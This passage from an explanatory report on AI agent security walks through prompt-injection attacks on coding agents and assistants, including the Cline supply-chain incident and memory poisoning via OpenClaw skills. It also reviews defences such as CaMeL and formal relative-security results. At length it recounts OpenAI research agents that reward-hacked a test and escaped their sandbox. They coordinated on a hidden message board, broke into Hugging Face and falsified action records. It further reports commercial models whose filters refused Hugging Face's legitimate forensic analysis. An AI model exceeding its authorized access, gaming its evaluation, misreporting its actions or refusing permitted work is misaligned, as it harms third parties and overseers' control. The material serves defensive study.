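Friendly Fire and the fake bug report both depended on the model making a bad decision. But a harness is ordinary software, and an attacker can exploit some of its flaws without fooling the model. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues on a team at IBM Research tried to break into two commercial agent products, which they report on in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). They wanted to know whether companies with strict coding standards and security reviews build safer agents than open-source projects do.

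The first product helped developers fix bugs in projects on GitHub. Someone with no access beyond posting a bug report could make the assistant recommend a harmful fix, because it often relied on the report over the code when the two conflicted. The product's makers relied on a developer to approve each report before the assistant acted on it, but a report could contain text that the assistant read and GitHub did not show to the developer.

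The testers also ran their own programs on the server that hosted the assistant. The harness accepted only commands from an approved list, but some approved commands could start other programs. The container around the assistant was poorly isolated, so the testers reached copies of the code from other projects that used the product. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

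The second product let customers design their own agents and run Python programs on the company's servers. Customers could run the programs by asking the model or by using a debugging page that bypassed it. In one test, the model warned that the code might be unsafe and then ran it. The container where the programs ran had unrestricted internet access and held security certificates and details of the company's internal network. It also kept files between sessions, so one customer might have been able to see another's data.

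A model immune to prompt injection would have prevented much of the damage to the first product but made no difference to the debugging page. Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are, and Eykholt and colleagues had access to the first product's source code, which saved them time. Even so, most of their findings would have been familiar to the 1972 panel, which also found programs running with far more authority than they needed.

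Well-known coding agents have had the same kind of flaw. iHLS describes two in Claude Code, TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* covers one in Codex, and GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* (2026) lists one in a program that accompanies the coding assistant Cline.

| Product | What went wrong | What the user had to do |
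|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536) | It ran commands from a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project | Open a malicious project |
| Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852) | A project's settings could redirect its traffic and expose the user's access key | Open a malicious project |
| Codex (CVE-2025-61260) | It ran commands from a project's settings automatically | Use Codex in a malicious project |
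| Cline's Kanban server | It did not check which website was connecting, so a site could send text to a running agent | Visit a malicious website |

Engineers can repair each of these flaws completely, as OpenAI did with the one in Codex by blocking the setting that allowed it, but nobody knows how many remain. In both respects, these flaws resemble the ones in Firefox more than they do EchoLeak.

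### OpenClaw and its add-ons

OpenClaw, which became very popular in early 2026, is an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, use a browser and edit files, usually with all the permissions of its owner's account. Eykholt and colleagues examined its code in February 2026 and found many protections, including lists of approved contacts and containers for running tools, but its main session ran outside any sandbox by default. An injected instruction could therefore, in principle, make the agent change its own settings to switch off these protections.

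They also point out that the rules are complicated. An owner can set permissions for the whole system, one agent, one conversation or one tool, and it is hard to predict which setting will apply. Frustrated owners may loosen the rules. OpenClaw's listed defences included formal verification of several components, but its developers have since withdrawn the proofs from public view, so outsiders can't tell what the proofs showed. The assistant also had a conventional flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker run code on the owner's machine after one click.

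Owners can extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons downloaded from an online store called ClawHub. A skill can contain instructions as well as code, so a malicious one doesn't need to look like malware. The security company Snyk documented a campaign in which skills on ClawHub altered the files that store agents' long-term memory. OpenClaw's defences include scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that looks for known malware.

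Memory files matter because an agent reads them again in later sessions. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on these files with Claude Code and Codex in an invented user's workspace. Text from outside rarely caused either agent to overwrite its own memory files. But when malicious instructions were already in those files, the agents often treated them as the owner's wishes, and the effect could carry over into later sessions. The attacks' success rate varied a lot between models and goals. The result is fairly encouraging for the bookkeeper, whose assistant would probably not rewrite its memory because of an invoice. It is less encouraging for people who download add-ons or copy somebody else's settings, because doing so puts a stranger's text in the files where the agent looks for its owner's instructions.

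### Attacks by people who were not researchers

The best-documented real attack took place in early 2026. Cline's developers had set up a Claude-based agent to sort the bug reports on their public GitHub page. Anyone could post a report, and the agent could run commands.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) pieced together what happened from public records. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, had privately reported the danger to Cline on 1 January, but Cline did not respond to that or to three later messages. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's code, where somebody else apparently found it. On 28 January that person posted a bug report with an injected instruction in its title. Cline's agent followed the instruction, which let the attacker run code in Cline's automated systems and eventually steal a token for publishing Cline's software.

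Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent about half an hour later. But the stolen token still worked, and on 17 February someone, presumably the same attacker, used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw without the user's permission. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

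Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) stresses that this was the only change and that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter trying to prove a point, since the same account had just been probing a test project that another company had set up for bug hunters. Fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected, because automated systems download software too. Still, *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* records that Microsoft's security team noticed what it called a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

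The case nevertheless supports all four steps of the argument. A flaw existed, two people found it, one of them exploited it, and thousands of unwanted installations followed before anyone stopped it. The attacker could have published malware just as easily. Cline missed several chances to prevent the installations. It had almost four weeks before the attack to act on Khan's first message, and cancelling the token on 9 February would have prevented the bad release. An agent that only sorts bug reports also has little need to run commands.

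Evidence about other real attacks is thinner. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added a hidden instruction telling AI agents to delete the user's jqwik tests and code. AI Now Institute reports that Claude Code caught it but other agents did not. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes live websites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text intended to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. These websites show that people are attempting such thefts, but not whether any agent has paid. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

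Counting entries in public lists of AI incidents can overstate how often attackers succeed, because some entries describe demonstrations rather than real attacks. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the organization's incident monitor with an AI-written summary, refers to "direct harm to developers", but the event it describes is a demonstration by researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN.

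There may also be victims nobody knows about. EchoLeak could have made Copilot hide the email responsible, and ShadowLeak would have sent data from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer could not see it. Investigators could reconstruct the Cline attack because it happened on a public website that archives posts. An attack on a private mailbox leaves no such record, so the small number of known victims is only weak evidence that there have been few.

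## An agent design meant to make injected instructions harmless

After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, Copilot's model could still mistake an outsider's text for an instruction. Several security experts think language models may always have this weakness. If so, the best hope is to design agents so that a model that follows injected instructions can do little harm.

### What the experts claim

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warned that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. He therefore advises engineers to use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

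Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Atlas is a browser with an agent that clicks and types for its user. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack this agent by trial and error. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email planted in the inbox made the agent send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and expects this cycle to keep lowering the risk. It calls firm guarantees "challenging" rather than impossible.

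In April 2025, Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that one new design, CaMeL, "seems like an important advance". That August, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier (2025) wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In a later passage quoted by Willison (2025), he and Barath Raghavan gave two reasons to expect the problem to last. Tokens carry no mark of authority, and every proposed remedy creates new openings for attack. They argue, for instance, that splitting the work between two models doubles the attack surface.

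All of this is good reason to doubt that anyone can make a model immune to injected instructions. But an agent that contains a vulnerable model isn't necessarily exploitable, because the harness controls which of the model's outputs take effect.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. In every method, the attacker repeatedly proposes text, sees how well it works, and revises the most promising attempts. Some tests automated this process with calculations on the model's internals, a second model trained to write attacks, or a search guided by a language model. In others, more than 500 people competed to find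 attacks.

| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the prompt to emphasize the user's request or safety rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Screening text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90%, except PIGuard (71%) |
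| Running a hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 76–95% for MELON |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defenses.

These results come from a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power, and their search against the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the bookkeeper could not. Also, two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers for themselves, which is a different problem. But the human competitors, who had only limited feedback, collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues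 still think detectors are worth having because they stop careless attackers.

A much weaker attacker can also get past defences. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use and learns only whether each attack succeeded. A language model revised each attack just six times. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the revised ones. It also blocked a lot of harmless text that the agent needed.

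### Current models and repeated attempts

Newer models resist attacks much better. When no defence was used, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 52% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, but in only about 2% against Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025.

Some of the most recent published attack success rates are in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as reported by manveerc in *The Prompt Injection Problem*. When the model was operating a computer with every safeguard on, an automated attacker succeeded 8% of the time on the first attempt and 50% of the time with unlimited attempts. In coding tasks, the rate was 0%, but this showed only that Anthropic's automated attacker had failed. Five months later, Milanov and Khlaaf succeeded with a different approach, their Friendly Fire attack on Claude Code, which they designed for Sonnet 4.6.

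Low rates add up over repeated attempts, as they do over many targets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Real attempts are not independent, though. If they were, an attacker with an 8% chance each time would pass 50% by the ninth attempt and almost certainly succeed by the hundredth. In Anthropic's test the rate stopped at 50% however many attempts the attacker made, presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. The 63% is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows why a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a poor one against a persistent attacker.

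By March 2026 OpenAI was also putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from successful attacks. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack that read like an ordinary office email and worked half the time in testing. Detecting such a message is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker. Some callers will certainly deceive the worker, so the employer caps the refunds any one worker can give. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard, which checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for permission.

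### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes this idea much further. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how the design developed from Willison's earlier proposal, the dual-LLM pattern.

In that pattern, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answers in named slots, which the privileged model can use without reading their contents. An injected instruction to delete files has no effect, because the model that reads it can't delete anything. But the quarantined model can still put a false answer in a slot. If the user wants a document sent to an address mentioned in some notes, anyone who can edit the notes can supply a different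 address.

CaMeL adds a way to follow each piece of data. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any untrusted text arrives, so that text can't add steps to the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must return a particular kind of value, such as an email address.
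4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, and then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities. They are tags on data, whereas a capability in seL4 gives a program access to something.

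Suppose the bookkeeper writes, "Send our March statement to the paper supplier. The address is in their latest email." Under the firm's policy, the agent may send private files to addresses in the firm's contact list, but must ask about any other address that came from outside.

| Step of the program | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the supplier's latest email | the email's text | from an outsider |
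| Have the quarantined model find the address | an email address | from an outsider (inherited) |
| Fetch the March statement | a file | private to the firm |
| Send the file to the address | depends on the policy | |

If someone has added a line to the email telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program has no such step. If the line instead gives a false address, the quarantined model may well return it. The interpreter then detects that a private file is about to go to an unlisted address that came from outside, and it asks the bookkeeper whether to send it. Neither protection depends on a model recognizing the attack.

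The labels record where the address came from, but not whether it is right. If the supplier has moved to a new address, the bookkeeper gets the same question. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who get too many questions start approving everything. Willison is nervous about any scheme that asks ordinary users to think about security policies, but he called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

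A simpler approach is to limit only which tools the agent can reach. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, a 2026 paper, the kernel lets an agent call only the functions that a careful author would grant for the task. An agent paying a bill then couldn't invite strangers to the company chat. But it would still need the payment function, so an injected instruction could change who gets the money, which is the kind of attack CaMeL's labels are meant to stop.

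### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers said that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and chat systems, and 35 goals for an attacker. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 review, also reports that CaMeL performs about as well on the tasks as other agents. Later tests by other researchers confirm its security but not its performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

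Ma and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, their results were:

| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52% | 67% |
| DataFilter | removes suspected instructions | 33% | 65% |
| PIGuard | blocks suspicious text | 28% | 44% |
| Progent | limits tool calls to a policy that can change during the task | 8% | 63% |
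| DRIFT | holds the agent to a plan, with a model as judge | 6% | 49% |
| ROPE | requires sensitive values to come from the user | 4% | 60% |
| CaMeL | fixes the plan and labels all data | 0% | 26% |

Across the five models tested, CaMeL let through 0% to 1.8% of adaptive attacks and completed 26% to 53% of the tasks. These tests may understate what CaMeL can do, because both teams had to adapt its software and most of the models were small. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or reword the prompt.

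On the benchmark, CaMeL looks like a poor tradeoff for a model that already resists most attacks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from about 2% to 0.5%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 70% to 40%. The argument for using it anyway is that its protection should also hold against attackers much better than the ones in the test. A benchmark can't measure this, so the argument has to rest on CaMeL's design.

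### Tasks and attacks outside the design

Some tasks don't fit CaMeL because nobody can write the plan in advance. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. The agent can't do this if it must choose its actions before reading the page, but if it takes its actions from the page, it will obey whoever wrote it. Ma and colleagues found that requests like this were the most vulnerable to attack. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 88% of such cases, compared with 43% when the request spelled out the action and all its details.

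The design is also poorly suited to operating a computer by looking at the screen, because each click depends on what the last one did. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version whose plans try to anticipate what the screen will show. These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. At many branches, the program chooses its next step based on what is on the screen, so anyone who controls part of the screen can influence that choice. Teams of agents are also difficult to protect because they pass untrusted text to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to such teams. Giving each agent its own CaMeL caused the largest drop in completed tasks, and protecting the messages between agents usually caused a small further drop.

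CaMeL also does nothing to make the quarantined model's answers correct. Instructions hidden in an invoice could make it report the wrong total, which the bookkeeper would then read in the summary. The firm might pay too much even though no data leaked and no forbidden action took place.

### Measuring an agent against one that never obeys

CaMeL's developers argued from its design that it is secure, but did not prove it. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proved results about simplified agents of this type. These agents follow a plan fixed in advance, and a monitor allows or refuses each tool call. Claude models helped write the proofs, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them.

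The first problem was to define security. The usual standard is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. The confidentiality proof for seL4 uses this standard. Noninterference suits a kernel, but a useful agent often has to reveal some private information. Suppose Alice's assistant answers anyone's request for a meeting by sending her calendar. An attacker who requests a meeting will see the calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it does exactly what Alice wanted. The traditional alternative is to specify what the agent may release for each task, which is a lot of work.

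Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The attacker can tell two secrets apart if some input leads to different observations depending on which secret is the true one. An agent is relatively secure if

pairs the attacker can tell apart (real agent) ⊆ pairs the attacker can tell apart (reference agent).

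If an injected instruction makes Alice's assistant send her calendar, the attacker gains nothing new, because they could have got it with an honest request for a meeting. But if the assistant also has a password reset code and the injection makes it send the code, relative security fails, because no email would make the reference agent reveal it.

The definition is sometimes too permissive. Suppose an agent's job is to tell anyone whether their guess at a four-digit code is right, and an injection makes it send the whole code. The agent still counts as relatively secure because an attacker could already have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them, even though one guess would normally reveal very little. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this agent by requiring the reference agent's inputs to be chosen without regard to the secret.

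When an agent with what Dongol calls a fence first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could call. The main result is that any such agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, and also meets the stricter version. The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. They act identically until the first untrusted read. After that, the real agent may attempt extra calls while the reference agent waits, but the monitor refuses each call without the attacker seeing anything. All other steps are the same, so the attacker sees the same messages from both agents.

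This design is close to the rule David C recommends, but it comes with a proof and specifies exactly when the restriction must take effect. If the plan reads the email before removing the sending tool, an injected call can run in between. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call, that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker can't see timing. It also assumes that showing the user a reply has no outside effect, such as loading an image, an assumption that EchoLeak broke.

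Dongol also examined 25 small example agents, and several results bear on real designs:

- Marking untrusted text, as Spotlighting does, gives no guarantee, because nothing forces the model to respect the marks.
- If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injected message can use up the approval. Approving the exact message prevents this, though an attacker who can time the replies may still learn something.
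- An agent with labels like CaMeL's is secure in the example, but only because the monitor also refuses the honest reply. It leaks if the attacker can see the refused requests.
- Labels on data can miss a leak through the program's choices. If the program sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer, neither message is secret, but the choice between them can be. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to stop this, which Dongol has not yet analyzed.

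A monitor that refuses everything would also pass, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job. The theory covers leaks but not injections that make an agent do damage without revealing anything. It also leaves out agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along, as most of the coding agents that researchers took over do.

### The available guarantees and their price

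Nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will ignore injected text, but engineers can keep that text from adding steps to the agent's plan if they fix the plan beforehand and the harness enforces it. The agent then can't do tasks that require it to work out what to do as it reads. Engineers can also stop private data from going to unapproved recipients if the labels and policies are right, but users will have to answer more questions and the agent will refuse some legitimate requests. Taking away tools once the agent has read untrusted text gives the strongest guarantee, but it also limits the agent the most. For example, an agent that has lost its email tool can't reply to the message it has just read.

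Other designs reduce task completion less, but they have weaker results and may not work as well on harder tasks. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that Progent and ROPE lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points with three of the models, but by about 11 and 16 points with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. They also tested both defences on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks. There, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 47% of tasks with no defence, 43% with ROPE and 7% with Progent. ROPE let through about 3% of adaptive attacks. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

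The bookkeeper's firm could get strong protection without giving up much, because the job hardly changes from day to day. The agent fetches the invoices, extracts the amounts, adds them up and sends the summary to one address that the firm chose in advance. No invoice needs to influence the steps or the recipient, though a person should still check large totals. If the bookkeeper instead told the agent to "deal with whatever is in the inbox", its actions would have to depend on the content of the emails, and none of these designs could offer the same guarantee.

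## OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

CaMeL and similar designs protect an agent from outsiders. In July 2026, agents that no outsider had attacked broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were being evaluated on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test that Wang and colleagues had published in May, and broke in to get a better score.

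The fullest account is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents wrote to one another and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

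### Two months of warnings

OpenAI runs many of its agents in containers without internet access during training and tests. In spring 2026, many of these agents could use a package server that downloaded software from the internet for them and kept copies. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, and OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for it.

On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and eventually attacked the package server to try to reach the internet through it. The attack failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and so came to use the server as a message board. They needed no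 exploit to do this, because the shared credential let agents write files that other agents could read.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, helped in part by information from the board. At about that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The security incident responders did not learn how important this was until much later.

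On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in how the server renewed credentials, and used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning on OpenAI's internal network and raised an alarm. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run, and found agents using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

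The agents continued for another week, until their traffic knocked out the server late on 4 July. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator control. The responders took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. They also rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

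### From the package server to Hugging Face

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. Later that day they started new message boards, and on the main one they wrote messages as folder names. Most of these agents were instances of an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Part of its training took place while the first message board existed, so it probably kept the habit of using one after OpenAI erased the messages.

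On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it got out by exploiting the package server. Agents also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a password, and used it as a base for later attacks. They did not compromise Modal's own systems.

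The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal some of its files, including credentials. About eleven hours later, another agent used a second flaw in the same service to run commands on a server.

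In less than 13 hours, the agents then went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of computers that run a company's services). By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers (the programs that process users' datasets), downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging and private network.

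Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the attackers altered the public models, datasets or applications on its site. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and report the break-in to the police. An attacker that wanted to do harm could have done much more damage with the same access.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through alarms, flagged it. The company cut off the attackers on 13 July. Its staff then tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, which they could run on their own machines. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose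 agents were responsible.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, when agents were taking over one of its internal clusters. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. That day agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as keys and passwords.

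While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, a day after making the connection and eight days after Hugging Face stopped the attack.

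### About 1,200 agents on a message board

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were instances of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board, but many of the others may never have come across it. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

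The agent that started the board named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, which it had decided was impossible. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived. PHASEONE10841 gave it its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. Agents claimed jobs, asked one another to wait and vetoed proposals. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But they often coordinated badly. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

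An agent working alone could not have done some of what they did. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. Agents on the board that were about to finish left programs running to report back afterwards, and one of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. Agents that ran these experiments risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

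Posts on the board also weakened some agents' objections. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test's own target. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another OpenAI agent rather than an attacker. A model trained to distrust emails from strangers might still obey a message that seems to come from an agent it works with.

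Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few left the board or refused to take part. One agent asked on the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), even though the board's users were breaking into computers. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

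### What the agents wanted

This was a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by a route its designers did not intend. In ExploitGym, the secret that an agent has to retrieve is called a flag. Before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Even if all 198 came up, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks (198 divided by 0.93), so no more than 15 of the 700 solved tasks were among them. An unsolved task was therefore

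(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's developers that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Either the estimate is too high or the models had solved some of these tasks in unintended ways. OpenAI's scorer would have counted those solutions because it checked only the flag.

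In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of them had a different motive. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. But they had read in the published paper that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended vulnerability, and they expected to fail that check. They hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain information about the check that would help them get around it.

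An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour supports this. It found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Around 60 were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap because a record of an earlier attempt might also reveal how the scorer works.

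OpenAI had never switched on the second check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the attack did nothing for the agents' scores. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had. They were responding to a rule that did not apply to them, so to predict reward hacking, designers have to consider both what the scorer rewards and what a model expects it to reward.

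The agents also expected the scorer to read the records of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the records they examined, or about 7%. All of these entries were small tests, and the agents almost always reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be about different logs, but the disagreement matters because OpenAI now relies more heavily on monitoring what its agents do.

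### What training had rewarded

OpenAI searched old training records for the origins of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a local social media site show a particular time, although the site had no way to set one. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and again earned a reward.

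Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so these rewards taught the model to search its surroundings for another way in when its ordinary tools failed. OpenAI found that this searching became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents first learned to do this from legitimate teamwork exercises.

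The examples show that OpenAI rewarded behaviour very like the behaviour in July, but not how much those rewards contributed to the attack, because the evidence is a trend within a training run. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board, and for this test it had let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can pay for. The behaviour would be hard to train away because OpenAI often wants its agents to find clever shortcuts.

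### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were good enough. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

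The investigators estimate that their data covered well over 95% of the activity on the main board and a bit over 90% of what the agents on it did. There were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. The investigators did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because it matches the result of a simple text search, but the findings about motives depend much more on the model's judgement.

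### New flaws and ordinary failures

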